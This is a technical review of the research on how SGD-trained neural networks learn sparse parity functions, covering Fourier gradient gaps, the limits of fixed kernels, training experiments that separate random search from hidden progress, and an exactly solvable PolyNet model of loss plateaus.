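The gradients are shown as absolute values. According to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 150 times as many examples are enough to get all 51 entries right with 99% probability. Exhaustive search needs only slightly more examples than the number of bits in the last column.

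No other choice of weights would do much better for all sets at once. By Parseval's identity, a function with values between $-1$ and $1$ cannot have every coefficient of order $k-1$ larger than $\binom{n}{k-1}^{-1/2}$. For triples at $n = 51$ this bound is 0.0069, and majority's coefficients are a third of that size. The exponent $k-1$ also matches the exponent in the number of examples that the statistical query bound suggests for a network of fixed width.

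Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, reach a similar limit by bounding the number of neurons needed for a given gradient error. They study learners that receive only gradients with errors of up to $\tau$ and that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient entry they receive is zero. Up to logarithmic factors, such a learner needs about $n^{k-1}\tau^2$ sufficiently different neurons, not counting differences in the signs of their weights. The number of neurons can therefore stay fixed as $n$ grows only if $\tau$ is at most about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, the size of majority's gap. Neurons that read fewer bits can work with less precise gradients, but the network then needs more of them.

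### Even and odd parity orders

The argument so far works only for even $k$. Flipping all $n$ bits reverses the majority vote but leaves the product of an even number of bits unchanged. The contributions of $x$ and $-x$ to any even-order coefficient of majority therefore cancel, so these coefficients are all zero. When $k$ is odd, $k-1$ and $k+1$ are both even, so for $k \ge 3$ the average gradient is zero on every weight.

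An offset removes this symmetry. For example, with $n = 7$ and $k = 3$, a neuron with an offset of $-2$ activates only when at least five of the seven bits are positive. The 29 strings that activate it give a coefficient of $5/128$ on every pair and $-3/128$ on every set of four, so the relevant bits again have the larger gradient. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks failed on odd $k$ without such offsets.

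### From one gradient to a trained network

Finding $S$ in a gradient is not the same as training a network to predict the label. Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can do the whole job on a two-layer ReLU network with the hinge loss, under these conditions:

- The parity order $k$ is even, and $n$ is odd and at least of order $k^4 \log(nk/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss.
- The width $r$ is at least of order $k\,2^k \log(k/\varepsilon)$, which does not depend on $n$.
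- The batch size $B$ is of order $n^k \log(n/\varepsilon)$.
- The first-layer weights start as random signs, $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron has a twin with the same incoming weights and offset but the opposite output weight.

The expected loss then falls to $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, $r$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

The twins make the network's output exactly zero at the start. At zero output, the hinge loss has slope $-y$, the same as the correlation loss, so the calculation for one neuron still applies.

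Random signs do not reduce the gap. A neuron with weights $w_i = \pm 1$ takes a majority vote over the bits $w_i x_i$, and this changes only the signs of the Fourier coefficients. For a neuron with output weight $u = \pm 1$, the gradient becomes

$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\tfrac12\, u\, \chi_S(w)\, M_{k-1}\, w_i & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2pt] -\tfrac12\, u\, \chi_S(w)\, M_{k+1}\, w_i & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

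Since $M_{k-1}$ and $M_{k+1}$ have opposite signs, a small gradient step enlarges the relevant weights and shrinks the irrelevant ones in half of the neurons, and does the reverse in the other half.

The proof instead uses one very large first step. Weight decay at full strength erases the initial weights, so the new weights are a multiple of the gradient. With a learning rate of $1/(k|M_{k-1}|)$, each relevant weight ends up at $\pm 1/(2k)$, and each irrelevant weight is smaller by a factor of $(n-k)/(k-1)$. For $n = 51$ and $k = 4$, the two sizes are 0.125 and 0.008.

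The network also needs neurons whose relevant weights all end up positive. This happens when the $k$ initial signs on the relevant bits agree, which has probability $2^{1-k}$. One neuron in each pair of twins then has the right output weight. The output of such a neuron depends almost entirely on the sum of the relevant bits. As this sum rises from $-k$ to $k$ in steps of 2, the parity alternates between $1$ and $-1$. A combination of $k$ of these neurons with different offsets reproduces this alternation. The required width depends on the chance that the random neurons include all $k$ of them. For $k = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the required width is about 370.

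After the first step, the first layer stays fixed and SGD trains only the output weights. The hinge loss is convex in these weights, so there are no poor local minima, and a textbook theorem guarantees convergence.

A batch size of order $n^{k-1}$ is enough to identify $S$, but the batch size used is of order $n^k$ because errors in the irrelevant weights accumulate. Each neuron sums over about $n$ such weights, so random errors of size $\tau$ add up to about $\tau\sqrt n$. To keep this total small, each gradient entry must be $\sqrt n$ times more accurate, which takes $n$ times as many examples.

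The theorem shows that a network whose width doesn't depend on $n$ can learn a sparse parity from gradients alone. But it describes actual training runs poorly. At this batch size the relevant bits stand out after a single step, so there is no long period of gradual change. The constants are also far from practical. With $k = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the full statement requires $n$ to be above 14 million, while the experiments used inputs of a few dozen bits.

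### Why fixed features are not enough

In this proof, the first gradient step changes what the neurons compute. Much of the theory of very wide networks assumes instead that the weights barely move from their initial values $\theta_0$. The output is then nearly linear in the change:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

Training in this regime amounts to fitting a linear predictor on fixed features, one for each weight. The inner product between the feature vectors of two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The initial weights determine the features, so the features contain no information about $S$.

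A narrow network has too few features for this to work. Suppose there are $D$ of them. Their linear combinations form a space of functions with at most $D$ dimensions, while the $\binom nk$ parities of order $k$ are mutually orthogonal and have length 1. Projecting all the parities onto the space gives squared lengths that add up to at most $D$. On average over the hidden set, the best linear predictor therefore has a mean squared error of at least

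$$1 - \frac{D}{\binom nk},$$

and always predicting zero has an error of 1. This holds however large the predictor's weights are.

Barak and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 10 to perfect accuracy on $(30,4)$-parity. Such a network has 321 weights and offsets, while there are 27,405 possible sets of four relevant bits. If its features were fixed, the network could remove only about 1.2% of the squared error on average over these sets. It would need a width of at least about 860 to have as many features as there are parities, and this required width grows like $n^{k-1}$.

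Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, proved general limits of this kind for the squared loss. Their results also cover features drawn at random, as the NTK's are. For the hinge loss there is a similar limit, which also involves the size of the predictor's weights. Take any $D$ fixed features with values between $-1$ and $1$, and let $R$ be the largest allowed length of the weight vector. If

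$$D R^2 < \varepsilon^2 \binom nk ,$$

then for some hidden set the expected hinge loss stays above $1 - \varepsilon$. Predicting zero gives a loss of 1, so the predictor has learned almost nothing.

*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) applies the Parseval argument behind the statistical query bound to fixed features. For some hidden set, no combination of $D$ features with a weight vector of length $R$ has a correlation above $R\sqrt{D/\binom nk}$ with the parity, so the hinge loss is at least $1 - R\sqrt{D/\binom nk}$.

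These results bound the squared loss and the hinge loss, not accuracy directly. A predictor can have the right sign on most inputs and still have a large squared error. Kamath and colleagues point out that an equally strong bound on accuracy, proved in the same way, would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

Any fixed kernel needs on the order of $n^k$ examples to reach a low squared error, no matter how wide the network is or how long it trains, as Edelman and colleagues note. A kernel predictor trained with the usual penalty on large weights is a combination of $m$ functions, one for each training input. These inputs are chosen independently of $S$, so the same dimension count applies with $m$ in place of $D$. For $k = 2$, a fixed kernel needs about $n^2$ examples, whereas a network that changes its features can learn from about $n$, up to logarithmic factors.

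### Gaussian weights and small batches

Barak and colleagues observed successful training with uniform and Gaussian initial weights and with batches as small as one example, but their theorem covers none of these cases. Extending it requires proving a Fourier gap for neurons with unequal weights. Such a neuron computes a weighted majority, whose Fourier coefficients have no simple formula. The hard part is proving a lower bound on the coefficients of order $k-1$, which could happen to be close to zero.

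They measured these gaps at $n = 15$ by averaging over all 32,768 inputs. A fair share of random neurons with uniform or Gaussian weights had gaps comparable to majority's. The test was somewhat weaker than the definition because it compared only the largest relevant entry with the largest irrelevant one, so a positive result guarantees that the gradient reveals at least one relevant bit, but not necessarily all $k$.

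For $k = 2$, Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a much more standard training procedure works. The initial weight vectors point in uniformly random directions, as Gaussian vectors do, and SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss. Up to logarithmic factors, a batch size of about $n$ and a total of about $n$ examples are enough.

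While the network's output is small, each neuron develops almost independently. The gradient on one relevant weight is then the threshold function's coefficient on the other relevant bit, which is roughly proportional to that bit's weight. The two weights reinforce each other, and in many neurons their useful combination grows exponentially. Later these neurons' output weights also grow, which speeds up the growth of their first-layer weights. A small fraction of neurons can therefore come to dominate the network.

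For larger $k$, Kou, Gu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with $\sigma(z) = z^k$ in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024). The derivative is a polynomial of degree $k-1$, so it has no coefficients of order $k+1$, and the average gradient on irrelevant bits is exactly zero. This also works for odd $k$. The relevant signal is still only about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ of the derivative's typical size, so the noise problem remains. Their method uses only the signs of the gradient entries and needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples in total, but it keeps the random-sign initialization and large batches. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz that allows a batch size of 1, but with Gaussian inputs instead of random bits.

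The choice of initial weights matters most for long parities. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for Gaussian weights, the average squared Fourier coefficient of a neuron's threshold function on a set of $k$ bits is below $6e^{-k/4}$. Majority's coefficients can be much larger, of order $k^{-1/2}$ when the set contains all the bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference can decide whether training succeeds. With random-sign weights, a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all $n$ bits in polynomially many steps. With Gaussian weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss does no better than guessing in polynomial time whenever $k \ge n/2$. The network can still learn the full parity when Gaussian noise is added to the sign weights, if the noise's standard deviation is at most of order $1/n$.

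These negative results do not rule out Gaussian weights for the small parity orders used in most experiments. A 0/1-valued threshold function never has a squared coefficient above $\tfrac14$ on a nonempty set, and $6e^{-k/4}$ is below $\tfrac14$ only when $k \ge 13$. None of the proofs described here covers a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and small batches learning a parity of order 3 or 4 on random bits.

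The proof for ReLU networks uses only the gradient at the initial weights. With small batches, the weights start to move long before the sampling noise has averaged out, and the gap could shrink or disappear during training. Barak and colleagues tracked the gap in only one case, a single neuron with a sine activation, where it started somewhat smaller than the majority function's and grew during training.

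## Random search or steady progress: the training experiments

A flat loss followed by a sudden drop has two obvious explanations. Sampling noise may move the weights at random until they happen to land near a solution. Or the weights may move toward the solution the whole time while the loss barely changes, which researchers call hidden progress. For very large batches, the gradient calculation rules out random search, because the relevant bits stand out after one step. With small batches, each step is almost entirely noise, so experiments are needed to tell which explanation is right.

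The usual mathematical model of the random-search explanation is Langevin dynamics, a random walk with a slight pull toward lower loss. On a plateau the pull is close to zero, so the motion is almost entirely random. This explanation suits parity because a nearly correct set of bits predicts the label no better than a random set. It is also hard to rule out on speed alone, since a program that tests one random set of $k$ bits per step needs about $n^k/k!$ steps on average, which is the same order as the statistical query bound.

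### Fifteen kinds of network

Barak and colleagues first established how widely ordinary training succeeds. They trained 15 architectures with online SGD:

| Architecture | Variants |
|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU networks | Widths 10, 100 and 1000 |
| Two-layer networks with activation $\sigma(z) = z^k$ | Widths 10, 100 and 1000 |
| Single neurons with a trainable output weight | Four activations: a zigzag with $k$ pieces, an endless zigzag, a polynomial of degree $k$, a sine wave |
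| Single neurons without a trainable output weight | The same four activations |
| PolyNet | A product of $k$ weighted sums of the input |

The single neurons can represent parity because it depends only on the sum of the relevant bits. With a weight of 1 on each bit in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, a neuron computes this sum, and an activation that rises and falls at the right places turns it into the parity. A PolyNet represents the parity when each of its $k$ sums equals a different relevant bit.

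The experiments covered every combination of three input lengths ($n = 10$, 20 and 30), three parity orders ($k = 2$, 3 and 4), 11 batch sizes (the powers of two from 1 to 1024), three distributions of initial weights (uniform, Gaussian and random signs) and three loss functions. In every case, with at least one of four learning rates between 0.001 and 1, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps.

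This criterion allows up to 20 of the 25 runs to fail even at the best learning rate, so the result shows that ordinary training can find $S$ in all these settings, but not that it does so reliably. The step limit also doesn't rule out random search. The hardest task in the grid, $(30,4)$-parity, has 27,405 candidate sets, and a program that tried a random one at each step would find $S$ within 100,000 steps 97% of the time.

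Three other settings worked only with batches of at least 16 examples. Two were networks with exactly $k$ neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity, one ReLU and one polynomial. The third was a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It was trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Almost all the networks went through a long plateau and then improved rapidly. The exceptions were the polynomial networks of widths 100 and 1000, whose error fell steadily from the start. On $(50,3)$-parity, Barak and colleagues found that the error of polynomial networks fell faster as width and batch size increased, while ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size. Learning a parity therefore doesn't have to involve a plateau. They left the reason for the difference between the two kinds of network to future work.

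### What random search would look like

Suppose noise moves the weights at random through all possible weights. Random initial weights are spread over all $n$ inputs, and Barak and colleagues estimate that such a network has a $2^{-\Omega(n)}$ chance of correlating noticeably with a sparse parity. A random walk would therefore take time exponential in $n$, whatever the value of $k$. At $n = 30$, $2^n$ is about a billion.

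The measured times were far shorter, and on small instances they grew like a power of $n$, with a larger exponent for larger $k$. In the seminar slides *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, Edelman stresses how odd this would be for a random search, since the same architecture and algorithm behave differently for each $k$. A search confined to sets of $k$ bits would reproduce the scaling, but it would have to skip larger sets, and nothing in a ReLU network's random initial weights favors small ones.

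The spread of the training times is stronger evidence, because it also counts against a search over small sets. If every step had the same chance of finding $S$, the first step would be the most likely one to succeed, and each later step would be slightly less likely than the one before. The share of runs that finish within a tenth of the median time would be

$$1 - 2^{-0.1} \approx 6.7\% ,$$

or about 67,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. Some runs took much longer than the median, but random search would also produce a few very slow runs, so the slow runs do not help to separate the explanations.

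A search in several stages would produce fewer early successes. If a network had to find three relevant bits by chance, one after another, with the same average wait for each, only about 0.26% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. That is still about 2,600 runs in a million. Such a search would also require the loss to fall as each bit was found, but the parity loss doesn't fall until the network has found them all.

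If training were a random search, luck during training would also decide how long a run takes. To test this, Barak and colleagues started several runs from the same initial weights but trained each on a different stream of random batches. These runs took similar amounts of time, whereas runs from different initial weights took quite different amounts. An unguided random walk would gradually lose all trace of its starting point. The result fits the gradient calculation, in which the initial weights determine the Fourier gap and so affect how fast the relevant weights grow. The published curves come from batches of 128 examples, which average away much of the sampling noise, so chance probably matters more with a batch size of 1.

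In online training, widening the network did not give the speedup expected from parallel random search, in which $r$ neurons would finish about $r$ times as fast as one. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million on parities of order 3 with $n = 30$, 40 and 50, and ran each setting 1,000 times with a batch size of 128. Extra width mainly shortened the slowest runs. At $n = 50$ there are 19,600 candidate sets, so a million independent guesses would almost certainly have included the right one at the first step. With a fixed dataset, Edelman and colleagues found that width does act as a parallel search, for neurons that happen to start with useful weights.

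Noisy labels rule out another shortcut, imitating Gaussian elimination, which a network could in principle do with clean labels. Barak and colleagues trained a ReLU network of width 100 on $(50,3)$-parity with up to 49% of the labels flipped, and it still learned the relevant bits. With 49% flipped, the sum of two equations is right only 50.02% of the time, so elimination does not work. Averaging over examples still can, because the flips only shrink the gradient signal to 2% of its former size, and a learner can make up for this with about 2,500 times as many examples. The noisy runs took many more steps, and at a constant learning rate they did not always settle at 100% accuracy.

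The results on longer inputs fit neither random search nor the simplest account of steady progress. Random search over sets of $k$ bits would take about $n^k/k!$ steps at every input length, so its exponent would stay at $k$. In the experiments, the exponent $\alpha$ in a fit of the form $T \propto n^\alpha$ eventually grew as $n$ increased. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift too far before the noise has averaged out, which changes the gradient the batches are meant to estimate. If so, a learner that held the weights still until it had enough data would avoid the problem. The growing exponent is further evidence against random search, but it also puts training further from the statistical query bound on longer inputs. The claim that SGD learns near the computational limit therefore applies to small instances.

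### Weights that move during the plateau

All of these tests treat the network as a black box. Barak and colleagues also recorded the weights in a single sine neuron and in a two-layer network of width 10. During the plateau, the weights on the relevant bits gradually separated from the others. The loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

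Picking out the relevant weights requires knowing $S$. For a measure that works without this knowledge, Barak and colleagues took the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training:

$$\rho_t = \max_{j,i}\, \left| w_{j,i}(t) - w_{j,i}(0) \right| .$$

The idea is to treat each weight as a random walk with a drift. Suppose the average gradient moves a weight by $\beta$ per step and sampling noise adds a random change with standard deviation $s$. After $t$ steps, the drift has moved the weight by $\beta t$ and the noise by about $s\sqrt{t}$. The noise is larger at first, but the drift eventually overtakes it. For the largest of $n$ such walks, the noise reaches about $s\sqrt{2t \ln n}$, so the crossover comes at roughly

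$$t \approx \frac{2 s^2 \ln n}{\beta^2} .$$

For a neuron with equal weights and $n = 51$, this is around a thousand examples when $k = 2$ and around three million when $k = 4$, if the average gradient keeps its starting value.

With random labels there is no drift toward any set of bits, only noise. Barak and colleagues found that $\rho_t$ clearly separated this case from training on parity labels. On parity labels, $\rho_t$ grew while the loss was on its plateau, in a way that $n$ random walks without drift would not. They did not try to derive the exact path of $\rho_t$.

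This evidence rules out memoryless search but not every kind of search. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict when the run will succeed. Only a memoryless process, whose remaining time is independent of its current state, has no such measure. For a program that works through all $\binom nk$ sets in a fixed order, the number of sets tried so far is a progress measure. The separate growth of the weights on $S$ is stronger evidence, because a search through complete candidate sets would not favor the right bits before it reached the right set.

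Weight movement is also a crude measure. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tried it on a different task, in which a network receives two whole numbers and predicts whether both are even or both odd. The paper reports that the movement leveled off early in training, long before performance on new examples improved. So the measure does not work for every task with a plateau, even one that involves parity.

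*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also objects that measures based on weights show a growing resemblance to the final solution, but not that the network already computes anything interpretable. This objection has less force for sparse parity than for most tasks. A first-layer weight determines how strongly a neuron responds to a given bit, so a neuron whose largest weights are on $S$ has selected the right inputs. It may not have combined them into the parity, however, and the flat loss indicates that the network has not done so for most of the plateau.

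It also matters which layer is measured. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) studies plateaus in a related setting and proves that hidden features can change while the loss stays close to that of always predicting zero. It cautions against a popular measure, the average gradient outer product, which summarizes how sensitive the network's output is to each direction of the input. This measure also depends on the output weights, so a change in it does not prove that the hidden features have improved. Barak and colleagues' measure for two-layer networks avoids this problem because it includes only first-layer weights.

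The last piece of internal evidence is that the sine neuron's Fourier gap grew during training in ten runs by Barak and colleagues, which does not follow from any of their proofs. A rough calculation suggests that something similar happens in ReLU networks. For a neuron with equal weights, $n = 31$ and $k = 4$, it takes about 100,000 examples to reduce the noise in an averaged gradient to the size of the gap, and many times more to get every entry right. Yet with a batch size of 1, at least a fifth of the ReLU networks of width 10 solved $(30,4)$-parity within 100,000 steps, using at most 100,000 examples. Some neurons with unequal initial weights may have started with larger gaps. If not, averaging the initial gradient would not have been enough, and the changing weights must have strengthened the signal.

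### Noise as a cause and noise as an obstacle

Random-walk explanations remain common for grokking, in which a network fits a fixed training set perfectly long before it predicts new examples well. *Grokking Grokking* (2022) describes a network that first reaches an arbitrary solution to the training examples, after which gradient noise slowly moves it through many other solutions until it reaches one that also works on new data. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) likewise models the process as Langevin dynamics and uses the mathematics of chemical reactions, in which random thermal motion moves molecules over an energy barrier.

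*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) turns this picture into a testable formula. A penalty on large weights creates barriers that trap the network in states of low accuracy, and gradient noise eventually kicks it out. The waiting time $\tau_{\text{esc}}$ obeys

$$\ln \tau_{\text{esc}} \propto \frac{B}{\eta} ,$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate. Larger batches are less noisy, so the wait should grow exponentially with the batch size.

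Online parity training shows the opposite pattern. In the runs with flipped labels, Barak and colleagues found that small batches needed many more steps than large ones. Their theorem is consistent with this, since a batch of order $n^k$ almost eliminates the noise and lets a single step separate the relevant bits. If noise ended the plateau, reducing it should have made the plateau longer. This does not refute the noise-driven account of grokking, where the network reuses a fixed dataset and can get stuck in a solution that fits only the training examples. An online learner can't get stuck this way because every batch is new.

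Noise still makes up most of any single small-batch step. Edelman describes small-batch training of PolyNets as a random walk biased toward the relevant coordinates. Over a few steps, such a walk looks much like random search. The bias becomes apparent only after enough steps, and the loss is still flat for much of that time.

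## Why the loss stays flat while the weights grow

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but the predictions don't improve steadily with them. Barak and colleagues worked out why for a simplified PolyNet whose training can be solved exactly.

A PolyNet multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the input. In the disjoint PolyNet, each sum reads only its own block of $n' = n/k$ bits:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left( w_i \cdot x_{P_i} \right),$$

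where $x_{P_i}$ is the $i$-th block of the input and $w_i$ holds its weights. The hidden set contains exactly one bit from each block, which leaves $(n')^k$ possible sets. With $n = 400$ and $k = 4$ there are 100 million of them, about a tenth of all sets of four.

### An equation for the relevant weights

Let $z_i$ be the relevant bit in block $i$ and $v_i$ its weight, so that the label is $y = z_1 z_2 \cdots z_k$. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient for a weight in block $i$ is minus the average of three things multiplied together: the label, the sums of the other $k-1$ blocks, and the input bit that the weight multiplies. Because the blocks are independent, this average splits into one factor per block. Every other block $j$ contributes

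$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_j\,(w_j \cdot x_{P_j})\right] = v_j ,$$

since the irrelevant bits average to zero. Block $i$ contributes 1 if the input bit is $z_i$ and 0 if it is any other bit. In the limit of very small steps along the exact gradient, known as gradient flow, the relevant weights therefore obey

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j \ne i} v_j ,$$

and the irrelevant weights never move.

If every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights stay equal to one another. Their common value $w$ satisfies

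$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}, \qquad w(0) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t) = \big(1 - (k-2)\,t\big)^{-1/(k-2)} \quad\text{for } k \ge 3 .$$

The weight becomes infinite at time $t = 1/(k-2)$. When it reaches a value $w$, a fraction $1 - w^{-(k-2)}$ of that time has passed.

The error depends on how $w$ compares with the combined effect of the irrelevant bits. Each block's sum is $w z_i$ plus $n'-1$ random signs, which typically add up to about $\sqrt{n'}$ in size. The sign of the sum has a correlation with $z_i$ of approximately

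$$p(w) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2n'}}\right),$$

the probability that a normal variable with variance $n'$ falls between $-w$ and $w$. The network multiplies the blocks, so the correlation of its prediction with the label is $p(w)^k$, and its error is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\, p(w)^k$. For $k = 4$ and $n' = 100$, this gives:

| Relevant weight $w$ | Share of the time elapsed | Error |
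|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 49.998% |
| 2 | 75% | 49.97% |
| 5 | 96% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 8% |
| 30 | 99.89% | 0.5% |

The weight has doubled after three quarters of the time, but the error has fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. The weight reaches 10, the square root of the block length, after 99% of the time, and more than three quarters of the drop in error comes after that.

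The correlation loss equals $-w^k$, so it falls from $-1$ to $-16$ in the first 75% of the time. This decrease is small compared with the network's outputs, which typically have a size of about $(n')^{k/2} = 10{,}000$ from the start. It would also look flat on a plot of the whole run, because the loss reaches $-10{,}000$ by the 99% mark.

### How long the plateau lasts

The error falls to 49% when $w$ reaches a certain fraction of $\sqrt{n'}$, about one half for $k = 4$. Substituting a multiple of $\sqrt{n'}$ for $w$ in $w^{-(k-2)}$ shows that the remaining share of the training time is of order $(n')^{1-k/2}$. In their plateau theorem, Barak and colleagues prove that for $k \ge 3$ the error is 49% or worse for all but a fraction of that order of the training time. They also prove this for random-sign and Gaussian starting weights, up to logarithmic factors in the Gaussian case, provided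 the product of the relevant weights is initially positive.

The plateau takes up a much smaller share of the time for $k = 3$ than for larger parities. With blocks of 100 bits, its share is about two thirds for $k = 3$ and 99.96% for $k = 6$. For $k = 3$, the share reaches 97% only with blocks of 10,000 bits.

For $k = 2$ the equation becomes $dw/dt = w$, whose solution $w = e^t$ grows exponentially but stays finite at all times. Each doubling of the weight takes the same time, whereas for $k = 4$ each takes a quarter as long as the one before. With blocks of 10,000 bits and $k = 2$, the error falls to 49% about halfway through the time it takes to fall to 1%. With $k = 4$, it falls to 49% after 99.96% of the time it takes to fall to 1%.

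### Factors that amplify one another

Two properties of the product cause the plateau. First, the output improves only when all the factors are good. In the example with $n' = 100$, if three of the four blocks already reproduced their relevant bits perfectly while the fourth still had its starting weights, the error would be about 46%.

Second, the relevant weights speed up each other's growth, because each one grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If there are four and three of them are at 10, the fourth grows 1,000 times as fast as it did when those three were at 1.

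The second property, mutual amplification, makes the plateau last for nearly all of the run. The weights spend most of the run at values too small to affect the error, then pass quickly through the range where it falls. If they grew at a constant rate from 1 to 30 instead, the error would fall below 49% after 14% of the run and then keep falling steadily.

This suggests a condition for sudden learning that isn't specific to parity. The condition is that several components must all be right before the output improves, and progress in each one strengthens the training signal for the others.

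### The idealizations behind the theorem

With random signs, the product of the relevant weights starts out negative half the time, and all of them shrink at first. Their squares always change at the same rate, so weights of equal size shrink toward zero together and, under exact gradient flow, never recover. Gaussian weights have unequal sizes, so the smallest one reaches zero first and changes sign. The product is then positive and the weights start to grow, so for Gaussian weights a negative starting product delays learning but does not prevent it.

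**Exact gradients.** The time $1/(k-2)$ doesn't depend on $n'$ at all, so gradient flow alone cannot explain why longer inputs need more steps. Sampling noise supplies that dependence. For SGD with any batch size from 1 upward, random-sign weights with a positive product and a suitable learning-rate schedule, Barak and colleagues prove that the error falls below $\varepsilon$ with high probability within

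$$\tilde O\!\left((n')^{2k-1} \log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

steps, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A single example can produce gradient entries of size $(n')^{k-1}$, while the average gradient on a relevant weight starts at 1. The schedule makes the steps small enough that the accumulated noise in every weight stays below one half over all $T$ steps. The relevant weights then gain at least about $\sqrt{T}/(n')^{k-1}$, and this must reach roughly $\sqrt{n'}$.

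For fixed $k$ the bound is polynomial in $n$, but it is very loose. With $k = 4$ and $n' = 100$, it is of order $10^{14}$ steps even without the constants, a million times the number of candidate sets. The proof uses only the initial growth rate and ignores the acceleration. A rough calculation suggests that including the acceleration would reduce the bound by a factor of $n'$.

The correlation loss rewards larger outputs without limit, so the weights can grow to infinity. The squared loss would penalize the large initial outputs, so all the weights would shrink before the relevant ones grew.

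The growth equation does not depend on the assumption that each block contains one relevant bit. For a single neuron that takes all $n$ bits as input and has activation $\sigma(z) = z^k$, expanding the power shows that the relevant weights obey the same equation multiplied by $k!$, while the irrelevant weights again have zero average gradient.

Yet wide networks of such neurons were the exceptions in the training experiments, and their errors fell from the start. This may be because training pushes every neuron's parity component in the same direction, so the sum of these components grows in proportion to the width $r$, while the random parts of the neurons' outputs partly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt r$. The error of a wide network could then fall before any neuron's weights had changed much. If so, mutual amplification within each neuron does not guarantee a plateau in the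 whole network's error.

### The same equation in other networks

Similar equations appeared in the theory of neural networks well before the PolyNet. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions. Their output is linear in the input, but training is not linear in the weights, because the layers multiply one another. Suppose one component of the target has strength $s$, and the corresponding weights in $q$ layers start out equal. Up to a constant factor that sets the time scale, their product $u$ obeys

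$$\frac{du}{dt} = q\, u^{\,2-2/q}\,(s-u) .$$

In the PolyNet, the product $u = w^k$ obeys $du/dt = k\,u^{2-2/k}$, which has the same form as the previous equation while $u$ is small. The extra factor $s-u$ in the previous equation comes from the squared loss and slows growth near the target, which gives the curve its S shape. With one layer, $du/dt = s - u$, so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

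*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear networks with smooth activations. The first $q$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at scale 1. The time to leave the first plateau is then constant for $q = 1$, of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $q = 2$ and of order $\varepsilon^{-(q-2)}$ for $q \ge 3$. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not on the total depth. The PolyNet has the same split between two factors and three or more. Relative to its block, a relevant weight starts at about $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n'}$, and $\varepsilon^{k-2}$ then equals the fraction $(n')^{1-k/2}$ in the plateau theorem. But the proof does not cover parities of two or more bits, because it requires some single input to correlate with the label and in these parities none does.

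The same mathematics also describes how a single neuron finds a hidden direction. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) gives an approximate equation for how well a neuron's weight vector $v$ lines up with a target direction: 

$$\frac{d(v_1^2)}{dt} \approx 8a\,v_1^4 ,$$

where $v_1^2$ is the squared alignment and $a$ is the strength of the target component. For $k = 4$ the PolyNet's squared weight obeys $d(w^2)/dt = 2w^4$, which is the same equation with a different constant. Here too the loss stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops sharply.

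Unlike the plateau theorem, *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) includes sampling noise. It covers problems with one hidden direction in $n$ dimensions, where SGD uses one fresh example per step and keeps the weight vector at a fixed length. A random start has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$ with the hidden direction. When the correlation $c$ is near zero, the average loss falls in proportion to $c^p$, where the whole number $p$ is called the information exponent. Up to logarithmic factors, SGD needs about $n$ examples to find the direction when $p$ is 1 or 2, and about $n^{p-1}$ when $p \ge 3$. Once it reaches a fixed level of correlation, it can finish with a number of examples proportional to $n$. For $p = 3$, the first phase therefore takes about $n$ times as long as the second.

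*Awakening of the Buddha* proves a related result for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, with Gaussian inputs and targets built from cubic-like functions of a few hidden directions. At a point on the plateau, the network's alignment with the worst-learned direction has risen by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the loss is still close to its initial value of about 1. Fitting new output weights to the hidden features at that point would give a squared error at least 0.399 lower than the same fit at the start. The features are already useful, but the network's output is too small for this to affect the loss. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small initial weights, and the network it requires can be extremely wide.

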